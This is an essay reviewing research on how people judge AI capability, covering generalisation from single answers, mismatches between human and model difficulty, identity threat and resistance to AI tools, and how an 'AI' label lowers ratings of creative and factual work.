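After seeing an AI answer one question, people revise their expectations for some tasks but not others, whereas someone who assumed that a single ability lay behind every task would revise them all. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to logic. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate.

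For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would make people change it. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT picked the one that did about 81% of the time, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. According to BERT's predictions, a correct answer about a television sitcom has little effect on what people expect in arithmetic, but a wrong answer in chemistry changes what they expect on metabolism. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people assume there are several related abilities, with mathematics closer to physics than to literature. That would explain why so many pairs had no effect, but it also makes the theory harder to test unless researchers first measure which abilities people think are related.

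Errors changed people's minds more often than successes. BERT estimated the average chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour would hardly affect expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would affect them. The single-ability model predicts this when the first question is the easier one.

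Generalising like this can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong. The user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

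Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models against the generalisations that BERT predicted. GPT-4 ranked first when the imaginary user would rely on a model at 50% confidence, but last when the user required 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the argument for why it could happen. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models scored 0.392 and 0.379, a tiny gap given that the test used 500 sampled pairs of questions and replaced real users with BERT's guesses. The individual examples are more convincing. Llama 2 answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, but failed to tell which of two short scenarios was clearly wrong, a stabbing or a parent taking away a child's games.

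### Whether newer models fail where people fail

ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are all old. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that projection is no better a guide to newer models, because their errors don't follow human difficulty any more closely, although this depends on the task and the model.

Mathematics provides some of the best data. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates based on hundreds of thousands of examinees. Human error rates explained 27% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy when the models had to answer immediately, and 18% when they could reason at length first. In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, the figure for ChatGPT 3.5 was 0.2%. Knowing which questions people found hard would therefore have helped somewhat in predicting a typical model's results on the Korean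 exam.

The gain was smaller for the strongest models. When the share of examinees who missed a question rose by 10 points, GPT-5.1's error rate rose by 7.4 points if it answered at once but only 1.4 points if it reasoned first. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rises were 8.1 and 3.2 points, and for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning the rise was 0.1 points. This is partly because a model that gets 98% right makes too few errors to follow any pattern closely. The exact figures also need some caution, because the line that Park and colleagues fitted for Gemini implies a negative error rate at every level of difficulty, which is impossible.

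Extra reasoning occasionally led a model to miss a question it would otherwise have got right. On one question that 38% of examinees missed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was right when it replied briefly but wrong in all five attempts when it reasoned at length. Park and colleagues found such reversals on 2% to 5% of the easier questions, depending on the model. Few people would expect longer reasoning to make a system fail a fairly easy problem.

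In word puzzles, what people find hard only loosely matches what models find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that language models generally did better on Dutch puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong. Such successes are therefore ordinary for this model, and an observer who takes one as a sign of exceptional ability will expect too much elsewhere. Errors on easy words can be just as misleading. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them.

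Other tasks show no link, or a reversed one. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short exam answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how well the systems performed. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models. Familiar tasks can also become harder for AI in ways that users may not expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem can make AI systems much less accurate.

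People might predict a new model's performance better from an older model's performance than from what people find hard. In the word-puzzle study with "data" and "papa", the puzzles that were hard for one model matched those that were hard for other models more closely than those that were hard for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to estimate how hard exam questions were for students. The models' estimates were closer to each other than to the students' results, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

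*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a reason why human intuition fails here. A competent adult who keeps failing notices and tries something else. The paper describes an AI model that repeatedly failed at a chess task, although it was an excellent programmer and had already loaded software that could have checked its answers. People would expect a skilled human programmer to use that software, but the same expectation may be wrong for an AI system.

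### Dismissal and overconfidence from the same habit

Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school exam and also miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Someone who hears about the exam first may trust the system with simple work it can't do, while someone who sees the miscount first may never try it on difficult work it can do. They reach opposite opinions by the same reasoning, because both treat the system as a person with one level of ability.

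Two such people can end up far apart even when they test the same system. Suppose a sceptic asks the invented system that passes 80% of every kind of task only easy questions, and an enthusiast asks it only hard ones. Both start out undecided, see the same share of correct answers, and update as in the earlier example.

| Answers seen | Sceptic's belief that the system is strong | Enthusiast's belief that the system is strong |
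|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 1 wrong | 17% | 73% |
| 8 right, 2 wrong | 38% | Over 99.9% |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | Under 1% | Over 99.9% |

Both of them have done the arithmetic correctly. A score of 80% on easy tasks fits a weak agent, who would get 60%, slightly better than a strong one, who would get 95%. On hard tasks, 80% is better than even a strong agent should manage. More evidence doesn't bring them closer to agreement, because neither questions which tasks should be hard for the machine.

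Dismissal is also harder to correct than overconfidence, because people who don't use a system never see it succeed. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a firm that judges AI entirely by what people find easy or hard can keep avoiding it indefinitely for this reason. As AI improves, such a firm is also predicted to adopt it too late and then use it for too much, including tasks that people still do better. The Morgan experiment tested only overuse, so late adoption remains a theoretical prediction.

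The sceptic and the enthusiast both lack results from the other kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system's usefulness depends on whether people can find out where it is reliable, as well as on its average accuracy. Participants in the black-box group seem to have found this out by practising on both sets of problems. By the end, their estimates of the AI's success on the easy problems were unrelated to their estimates for the hard ones.

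## Threats to standing and self-image

The sceptic and the enthusiast in the last example had nothing to gain or lose from their opinions. People whose pay or pride depends on a skill have a stake when a machine acquires it, and others often attribute their criticism of AI to wounded pride. That may sometimes be right, but a threatened person can respond in at least three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

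Suppose the translator from the earlier example, who translates at level 90, learns that her agency may buy a system that also translates at 90. She may persuade herself that it is really a 70 (denial). She may accept the 90 but decide that accuracy matters less in translation than she used to think (devaluation). Or she may accept that the system is good and that accuracy matters, but still argue against buying it because weaker colleagues could then match her (opposition). In a staff meeting, she might express any of these as "it's not that good". Only denial is a mistake about AI. It lowers A in V = A − Y, and a fair test of the system could show that she is wrong. A test would not settle the argument in the other two cases, because neither depends on getting the system's score wrong.

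### Being near the top

The fullest evidence on opposition comes from *More to Lose* (SimanTov-Nachlieli, 2024), which tested whether people become less keen on an AI tool when they learn that they are better than their peers at the task it does. In the first study, 209 business students guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. They then received made-up results, assigned at random, that told them they had either done well compared with the other participants or were average. Because of the random assignment, the groups should not have differed in real skill, which is an advantage over comparing experts with laypeople.

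Before a second round, the students read that everyone might get access to an AI system with "exceptional proven capabilities" in image processing. Of the high-ranked students, 24% said they would not include the AI if it were up to them, compared with 11% of the average-ranked students.

Four more studies followed, all with American employees. The table shows average support for the AI tool, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of the variation in support that rank explained.

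| Study | Participants | Task | Support, high rank | Support, average rank | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Guessing weights | 4.92 | 5.39 | 2% |
| 2 | 810 | Guessing weights | 5.33 | 5.81 | 3% |
| 3 | 395 | Guessing weights | 5.18 | 5.94 | 5% |
| 4 | 619 | A task from their own job | 5.15 | 5.39 | 1% |
| 5, ranks may change | 892, shared with the next row | Imagined programming job | 5.48 | 5.82 | 1% |
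| 5, ranks secure | | Imagined programming job | 5.91 | 5.62 | 1% |

The second study gave participants little reason to think the AI would be useless. They read that they had got either 80% or 60% of their guesses right, that this was either high or average compared with other people, and that the AI typically got 90.5% right. They also read that a bonus might depend on everyone's combined accuracy, and that the AI would be left out unless enough of them recommended it, so as far as they knew, recommending against it could lose them money. High-ranked participants still recommended it less strongly than average-ranked ones (6.88 against 7.49 on a nine-point scale), whether their own score was 80% or 60%. SimanTov-Nachlieli repeated the study with 400 British employees who used AI at work at least once a week and got similar results, so unfamiliarity with AI is an unlikely explanation.

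The numbers in that study also show why a top performer might hesitate. If everyone copied an AI that is right 90.5% of the time, someone at 80% would gain 10.5 points, someone at 60% would gain 30.5, and the 20-point lead would disappear. SimanTov-Nachlieli cites workplace research in which generative AI helped weaker workers the most, so people who expect AI to narrow performance gaps have some evidence for it.

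### Standing and self-confidence

High rank could also reduce support by raising self-confidence. If people decide whether to use a machine by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves (R = T − S), telling them they are good at a task should make them want less help. The students' reasons for rejecting the AI suggest that both motives exist. Of the roughly 26 high-ranked students who said no, about six mentioned their own ability and about seven mentioned losing their lead. One of them, already among the best, did not "want the bad ones to be good".

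SimanTov-Nachlieli's third study measured the two motives separately. Participants rated their confidence in their own next estimates and in the AI's, and said whether the AI would improve or worsen their standing. In a statistical model, standing accounted for 0.39 points of the fall in support and self-confidence relative to the AI accounted for 0.28 points. Each had an effect after controlling for the other.

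A high rank raised participants' confidence in themselves by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered their confidence in the AI by only about 0.1, a drop that could easily be due to chance. On average, the high-ranked participants trusted the AI's estimates about as much as their own, yet they were less willing than the others to see it introduced.

Both groups, however, leaned towards expecting the AI to help their standing more than harm it, though the high-ranked group was less hopeful. On the standing scale, where a score below 4 means that a person expects a net improvement, the high-ranked group averaged about 3.6 and the average-ranked group about 2.9. "Fear of losing standing" is therefore a strong description of what they reported.

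Money doesn't explain much of the effect. The students earned nothing for guessing well, and in the third study rank reduced support whether the bonus rewarded beating other people or reaching a fixed standard. Fear of losing one's job probably doesn't explain much either, since SimanTov-Nachlieli described tools that assist workers rather than replace them.

In the fourth study, employees described a task from their own job at which they were either average or among the best of their peers, then imagined a powerful AI tool for it. The high performers were also slightly less confident in the AI (5.36 against 5.54), a difference that chance would produce about 6% of the time. This could reflect slight denial, but the two groups described different tasks, and the tasks people excel at may be harder for a machine.

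### When rank is secure

The fifth study varied whether the participants' ranks were at risk. Participants imagined working as programmers at a company that was considering an AI tool for writing basic code. Some read that employees at other companies had all benefited equally, so nobody's rank was expected to change. Others read that some employees had benefited more than others and that ranks were expected to change. The top programmers supported the tool less than the average ones did when ranks could change, but more when ranks were secure.

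This reversal is the best evidence that standing affects support rather than merely correlating with it. However, the text that made ranks secure also promised top programmers as large a benefit as everyone else, so some of them may have worried about gaining little from the tool rather than about colleagues overtaking them.

The average programmers moved in the opposite direction, from 5.82 to 5.62, once the tool could no longer change their rank. Some of the enthusiasm for AI among ordinary performers may therefore come from hoping to catch up. Like the top performers' resistance, that part of their enthusiasm is not a judgement of the tool's ability.

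All these effects are small. Every group in every study averaged above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical high performer still favoured the AI, but less strongly. SimanTov-Nachlieli suggests the effects could be larger in real workplaces, where more is at stake. Threatened experts don't always resist AI, though. In *Identity Reshaping in Human-AI Collaboration*, Ma, Wu and Li agree that generative AI undermines the authority of high performers, but they set out to explain why some of them teach their colleagues to use it.

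### What people count as human

People in general can also feel threatened when a machine does something they thought only humans could do. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began to think about this when AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports their impression that people discussing such news grew defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Monin added that people responded to each advance by calling it "just mimicry and pattern matching". Someone who says this may be in denial if they expect the program to start losing, or may be devaluing the achievement if they don't.

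Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants. They first listed 20 human attributes. Ten are shared by AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive attributes.

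In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In another experiment, telling participants that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. Santoro and Monin also tested whether the effect came from thinking about any humanlike thing, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and concluded that neither could fully explain it.

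Participants were rating what matters in a human being, not what AI can do, so their answers show a change in values and don't prove that they were denying AI's abilities. Someone could believe the article and still conclude that love is more central to being human than they had thought. Accepting that machines are good at logic may even lead people to look elsewhere for what makes humans special.

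It isn't full devaluation either, because people rated the distinctive attributes as more essential without rating the shared ones as less so. Santoro and Monin had predicted both changes, but they stress in a summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that only the first occurred. Logic lost importance only relative to humour and love. The translator would be doing something similar if she valued accuracy as much as before but started to care more about her relationships with authors.

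Respondents to the preliminary survey rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, including "doing computations". This looks more like denial, since many of them must have underrated computers if they meant their answers literally. But nobody had threatened them beforehand, so the result can't show that threat caused the ratings.

The experiments also varied what people read, not how threatened they felt, so the role of threat is partly inferred. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people who use such tools every day still react the same way. The reaction may also depend on which abilities AI appears to have. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who encounter socially and emotionally capable machines see a humanlike mind in them and then judge real people to be less human. When the machines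 had abilities incompatible with being human, the effect reversed, and real people seemed more human by contrast. An article about a chatbot that jokes and consoles might therefore not make readers value humour and love more.

Art is harder to classify. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes experiments in which listeners liked the same music less if they believed AI had made it, especially if they considered creativity uniquely human. They may have heard faults that weren't there or cared less about qualities they did hear.

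### Wanting the credit

People can also resist a machine because it does something they want to do themselves. In *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni ran six studies of people who see an activity as part of their identity. The products were mostly simple, such as gearboxes and bread makers. Leung and colleagues argue that a keen baker wants to credit a good loaf to their own skill, which is difficult if a machine made it.

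Their fishing experiment is the most useful for telling denial from opposition. They asked 305 Americans to imagine borrowing either an ordinary fishing rod or one that sets the hook automatically when a fish bites. Half also imagined that fishing was an important part of who they were, even though they weren't particularly good at it. In that group, 45% chose the automatic rod, compared with 61% in the other. Both groups expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, by about the same amount. Those who imagined fishing as part of their identity were less willing to use a rod they believed was better, and their wish to take credit for the catch helped to explain why.

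Preferring to fish without an automatic rod fits the definition of algorithm aversion if the rod counts as an algorithm, but it isn't obviously a mistake. Someone who fishes for the pleasure of catching a fish by hand loses that pleasure by using the automatic rod.

Leung and colleagues found a similar result for real purchases in a survey of 150 car owners. Those who had identified more strongly as drivers two to six months earlier were more likely to own a manual car. The strength of this identity was not significantly related to how well they thought automatic gearboxes performed, and it still predicted their choice of car after the researchers controlled for driving expertise.

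Such people object to some machines but not others. In the baking study, participants who imagined being keen amateur bakers were much less willing than others to borrow a machine that bakes the whole loaf (0.12 against 1.52 on a scale from −3 to +3). They were about as willing as others to borrow one that only kneads the dough (1.08 against 1.25), a task that participants in a preliminary test thought needed less skill. Willingness also depends on the occasion. Of participants who imagined being keen cyclists, 57% accepted a free pedal-assist battery on a bike for weekend rides, compared with 80% on a bike for commuting.

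In the last study, Leung and colleagues used two advertisements for an automatic cooking machine. In one, the machine completed "the entire cooking process" at the touch of a button. In the other, it gave the user complete control over recipes, time and temperature. The more strongly people identified as cooks, the less they liked the first version, but identity made no clear difference to how much they liked the second. An experienced programmer might likewise reject an AI tool advertised as writing the code for them but welcome the same tool advertised as an assistant. Leung and colleagues didn't test this, and people may feel differently about a skill that earns them a living.

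### Help that nobody asked for

Many AI assistants now offer help before anyone asks for it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether this makes people feel less competent. In their first experiment, 761 American full-time workers imagined preparing a client presentation. They either asked for help or received an unrequested offer, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague. In the second, 571 workers imagined an AI assistant inside PowerPoint that helped on request, offered help, or attached a draft presentation without asking.

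Participants rated statements about self-threat, such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and about expected performance, such as "Using this help would increase my productivity".

| Help | Self-threat | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 5.79 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 5.08 |
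| PowerPoint assistant, requested | 2.47 | 5.52 |
| PowerPoint assistant, offers to help | 2.93 | 5.27 |
| PowerPoint assistant, attaches a draft | 2.84 | 5.38 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every case, and it made no detectable difference whether the helper asked permission first. The increase was largest for the human colleague, Taylor. Unrequested help from Taylor was about as threatening as unrequested help from ChatGPT, but asking ChatGPT for help was more threatening than asking Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people can return the favour.

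These experiments are unusual because they measured both self-threat and expectations of AI. Each extra point of self-threat was associated with expected performance that was 0.27 or 0.28 points lower. Unrequested AI help raised self-threat by 0.33 to 0.46 points, so threat would account for a fall of only about 0.1 points in expected performance. The total falls for AI were 0.14 to 0.25 points, and with roughly 190 people in each group, only the largest is bigger than chance would usually produce. Low expectations could also increase self-threat, since people who expect an assistant to be useless may find its offer more insulting.

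Even a larger fall in expected performance would not have demonstrated denial, because expected performance here means usefulness to the person receiving the help. An assistant could be right every time and still lower someone's productivity by interrupting them. The participants also never saw the AI's work, so they had no basis for judging its accuracy. The clearest result is again about opposition, because people were less willing to accept help they hadn't asked for.

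A capable assistant may be unwelcome because people recognise its ability. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 50 participants watched videos of team meetings that included either a more or a less competent AI. When the AI was less competent, participants generally felt more ownership of the work, found the job more meaningful and were in a better mood.

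### The search for denial

Sorting the main experiments by what they measured shows how little of this evidence is about denial.

| Research | What the researchers varied | Belief in AI's ability | Value placed on abilities | Support or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimanTov-Nachlieli | Rank among peers | Little or no change | Not measured | Lower with high rank, unless rank was secure |
| Santoro and Monin | Reading about AI | Not the outcome | Distinctive traits rose, shared traits unchanged | Not measured |
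| Leung and colleagues, fishing | Identity as an angler | No detectable change | Own credit mattered more | Lower |
| Harari and Amir | Whether help was requested | Usefulness slightly lower, accuracy not measured | Not measured | Lower |

No published experiment seems to have threatened people's standing or self-image, asked them to estimate an AI system's accuracy, and compared the estimates with its true accuracy. SimanTov-Nachlieli's third study comes close, since participants with more to lose rated their confidence in the AI's estimates. But they had just read that the AI had exceptional proven capabilities, which gave them little room to doubt its ability. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect, as the true change in confidence could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a small rise.

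*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster on ten studies, makes the strongest claim that threat causes people to deny AI's competence. Wang reports that people who see the relationship between humans and AI as zero-sum feel that AI threatens human identity, and defend themselves partly through "competence denial". The effect was stronger when AI was superior and on tasks that humans and AI share, as one would expect if people were protecting their self-image. The poster's abstract doesn't specify what participants were denying. Someone who disagrees that an AI system is "competent" may be underestimating its accuracy, or may accept its accuracy but refuse to call it competence.

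Research on forecasts also suggests that people believe what they would like to be true about AI. The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024) describes two experiments by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner with several hundred Americans. Participants tended to underestimate AI's future abilities, and they resisted the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. Meikle attributes this resistance to motivated reasoning, saying that most people don't want AI to be smarter than humans. The other part of the explanation is exponential growth bias, a difficulty with estimating repeated doubling that has nothing to do with threat. The article itself gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than 184 billion dollars, which is too low by a factor of about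 a million.

Surveys of workers can show whether threat and belief go together, but they can't settle the matter. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* reports that psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service who felt that generative AI threatened their professional identity were less inclined to use it than colleagues who thought it equally useful. Adding identity threat to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained only from 78.3% to 78.7%. But this small increase excludes any effect that threat has by making AI seem less useful, which is where denial would show up. Question order can also affect answers. In one of the studies in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, participants said whether they would work with AI before they rated how far it threatened human uniqueness,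 so their first answer may have influenced the second.

A better experiment could begin like SimanTov-Nachlieli's, with a randomly assigned rank. Some participants would then learn that everyone might get the AI tool, and others that nobody would. All would see the same sample of its work, estimate how many of 20 new problems it would solve, and be paid for accuracy. They would say separately whether they wanted the tool introduced. If high-ranked participants gave lower estimates only when the tool might be introduced, and those estimates were below its true score, this would be good evidence of denial. Without the payment, people who simply dislike the tool could give it a low score without losing money.

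## How the label "AI" changes the rating of the same work

People who mark down a machine's work may simply have noticed that it is worse. To remove that possibility, researchers give two groups the same poem or picture, and tell one group that a person made it and the other that AI did. Chance decides who joins which group. Any reliable difference between the ratings must then come from what people believe about the author, and this difference is the label effect:

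L = R("AI") − R("human")

R is the average rating of the work under each label, so a negative L is a penalty for AI.

The design shows that raters respond to authorship, but not why, because different reasons can produce the same L. Suppose a reader rates a love poem 5 out of 7 when she thinks a person wrote it, but would have rated it 4 if she thought AI did. She may expect machines to write badly and find faults because she is looking for them. She may think that a love poem is worth less when nobody was in love, or that AI companies exploited the poets whose work they used, and no improvement in the AI's writing would answer those objections. Or she may be protecting her pride as a writer.

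The size of the effect also depends on how the experiment is designed. Without a third group that sees no label, the experimenter can't tell whether "AI" lowers ratings or "human" raises them. Participants who see both labels can guess what the experiment is about. In the *Descriptive Statistics* that Zehnle and colleagues published with their meta-analysis of attitudes to AI, the average bias against AI was 0.38 standard deviations when the same people judged both AI and a human, but 0.19 when separate groups judged them.

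### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans reported two experiments with texts by ChatGPT. The "AI" label did not detectably change how 1,383 people rated short stories and factual accounts. Among 1,342 people who read poems about regret, memory and impermanence, the label lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mostly for first-person poems. The researchers suggested that people object when a machine writes as though it had lived a human life.

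Their later experiments gave this idea little support. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in 2026, combined the poem experiment with 15 more, for a total of 27,491 participants. The average penalty was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 scores about 4.7 with the AI label. Raj and colleagues tried to find out what made the penalty larger or smaller.

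| What they varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narrator | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking people to judge artistry or objective quality | No detectable change |
| An article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No detectable change |
| Describing the AI as if it were a person | Larger in one experiment out of five |
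| Saying that a person wrote the text using AI | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

With so many comparisons, one or two were likely to show a difference by chance, so the repeats matter. The researchers had expected several of these changes to make a difference.

ChatGPT wrote most of the texts, so Raj and colleagues used their last experiment to test whether the label merely helped readers notice real faults. They gave 1,572 people one of five prize-winning stories from a competition held between 2018 and 2022. Human writers had presumably written the stories without AI, so any signs of AI that readers found would have been imaginary. The AI label still lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had used AI lowered it by 0.390.

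The penalty lasted through more than a year of rapid progress in AI. The experiments ended in June 2024, so they don't show whether it has lasted through the progress since.

### Judging the slogan and judging its author

The label "AI" can lower people's opinion of the author much more than their opinion of the work. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half read that AI-powered marketing software had written the slogans, and half read that a marketing professional had written them. Participants also rated how meaningful the task was, before and after doing it, and could submit their own slogan at the end.

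| Fall with the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the author's creativity (1–5) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Slogans' creativity (1–5) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Slogans' persuasiveness (1–5) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Change in the task's meaning (1–7) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Share who submitted a slogan | 0.5 points | 4.4 points | 3.4 points |

The AI label lowered trust in the author about four times as much as it lowered ratings of the slogans. Reich and Teeny found a similar pattern in their experiments on creative confidence, where the label lowered opinions of the author's ability more consistently than opinions of the work. Participants evidently judged the author partly by reputation, even with the work in front of them. The quality of the work still affected opinions of the author more than the label did, at least in the experiment with good and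 bad cartoon captions. Replacing a bad caption with a good one raised the rating of its author's humour by 1.78 points on a seven-point scale, while replacing "AI" with "human" raised it by 0.79.

The label has a small effect on how meaningful participants found the task, and the effect is statistically significant only when Nikolova and colleagues combine the two countries. Dutch participants who thought a professional had written the slogans also rated the task 0.47 points less meaningful after doing it than before. Rating slogans about water therefore seems to have reduced the task's meaning far more than the label did.

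The "AI" label lowered the share of participants who submitted their own slogan by 3.4 percentage points. About 26% submitted one, so the label put off roughly one contributor in eight. Almost all of the effect came from the Netherlands, although the gap between the countries could be chance. Reich and Teeny had found the opposite effect, with a story labelled "AI" making their participants more confident and keener to write one. By the same reasoning, a marketing professional should have put more people off submitting a slogan than the software did. Nikolova and colleagues suggest instead that people see less need for a human contribution once a machine has done the creative part.

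Lower ratings don't always lead to different choices. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which 654 Americans read the beginning of a story by GPT-4. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated it as less authentic and creative, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to see the ending. Raj and colleagues likewise found no effect of the AI label on whether people gave up a 10-cent bonus to read another text. Some participants may give a low rating to express disapproval of AI, since doing so has no consequences for them, and then read on because they want to know what happens.

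Advertising is a possible exception. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes an analysis of eight studies in which disclosing the use of AI made an advertisement seem low-effort and reduced the share of people who clicked on it by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed machine efficiency.

### Art and the belief that creativity is human

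*Defending humankind* (Millet et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence linking the penalty for the AI label to human pride. It reports four experiments in the Netherlands and Britain with music, paintings and posters, each with 206 to 800 participants. People felt less awe at the same work when they thought AI had made it, and in the experiments that measured creativity, they also rated it as less creative. In the poster experiment, they were also less willing to buy it in a hypothetical scenario.

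The third experiment, with 404 people, also measured how strongly they believed that creativity is unique to humans. Only participants who scored high on this belief gave the "AI" painting lower ratings, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are labeled as AI-made* (2023).

UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) overstates this result in its headline. The researchers measured a belief about creativity, not a feeling of threat. Anyone who believes that only humans can be creative has to conclude that an AI painting isn't creative, and could do so without feeling threatened. The belief is also about humans in general, so a person who can't draw may hold it as firmly as a painter does. Because Millet and colleagues didn't assign the belief at random, something that goes with it, such as a general dislike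 of technology, could also explain the result.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) sorted the results of many earlier experiments by the kind of response they measured. The penalty for the AI label was moderate for the meaning people found in a work, but small for how they perceived it and for the emotions and value they attached to it. This could be because people think of a painting as a message from the painter, so learning that nobody sent it affects its meaning more than how it looks. The penalty also varied with age and the style of art, and De Rooij doubts that it is a fixed feature of how people respond to AI.

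### What readers prefer when they don't know

People can prefer AI work when they don't know who made it, yet rate work lower when they believe it is by AI. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) tested this with poems by ten well-known English-language poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. When 1,634 people guessed whether poems were by a human or AI, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems tended to rate the AI poems higher than the human ones, but those who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower, whoever had written it.

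Few of the participants were keen readers of poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that the participants liked the AI poems because these were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Someone who reads a lot of poetry might have preferred the difficult poems.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared the judgments of 28 specialists from leading graduate writing programmes with those of 131 lay readers. Each reader compared pairs of passages in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by AI, without knowing which was which. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the specialists strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers had no such clear preference. After the researchers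 trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the specialists preferred the AI passages, both for quality and for faithfulness to the author's style.

The specialists saw no labels, so a label can't explain their first verdict. But they may have recognised the AI passages by their clichés and judged them as if they were labelled. Detection software flagged 97% of the first set of AI passages and only 3% of the second, so the extra training made the writing harder to identify as well as better. AI writing could meet the specialists' standards, since they chose it once it no longer read like AI. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen it if it had been labelled "AI".

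### Where the label does little or helps

For factual or numerical work, the AI label often has no effect or even helps. The experiments on weight of advice showed that people can give an estimate more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Reich and Teeny's participants rated the ability of a factual paragraph's author at 5.04 out of 7 when the author was labeled "AI" and 5.19 when labeled "human". For a story, the ratings were 2.80 and 3.56. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling political arguments as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them (PsyPost, *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*).

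But the AI label can also lower ratings of factual writing. Long and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, gave 1,500 people public health messages and found that saying at the start that AI had been used made the messages less credible. Readers also retained 17% less of the information, perhaps because they paid less attention to a source they doubted. Revealing it afterwards did more harm to the reputation of the organisation behind the message. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that readers rated both argumentative essays and stories lower when they learned that AI had helped, especially if it had contributed new content.

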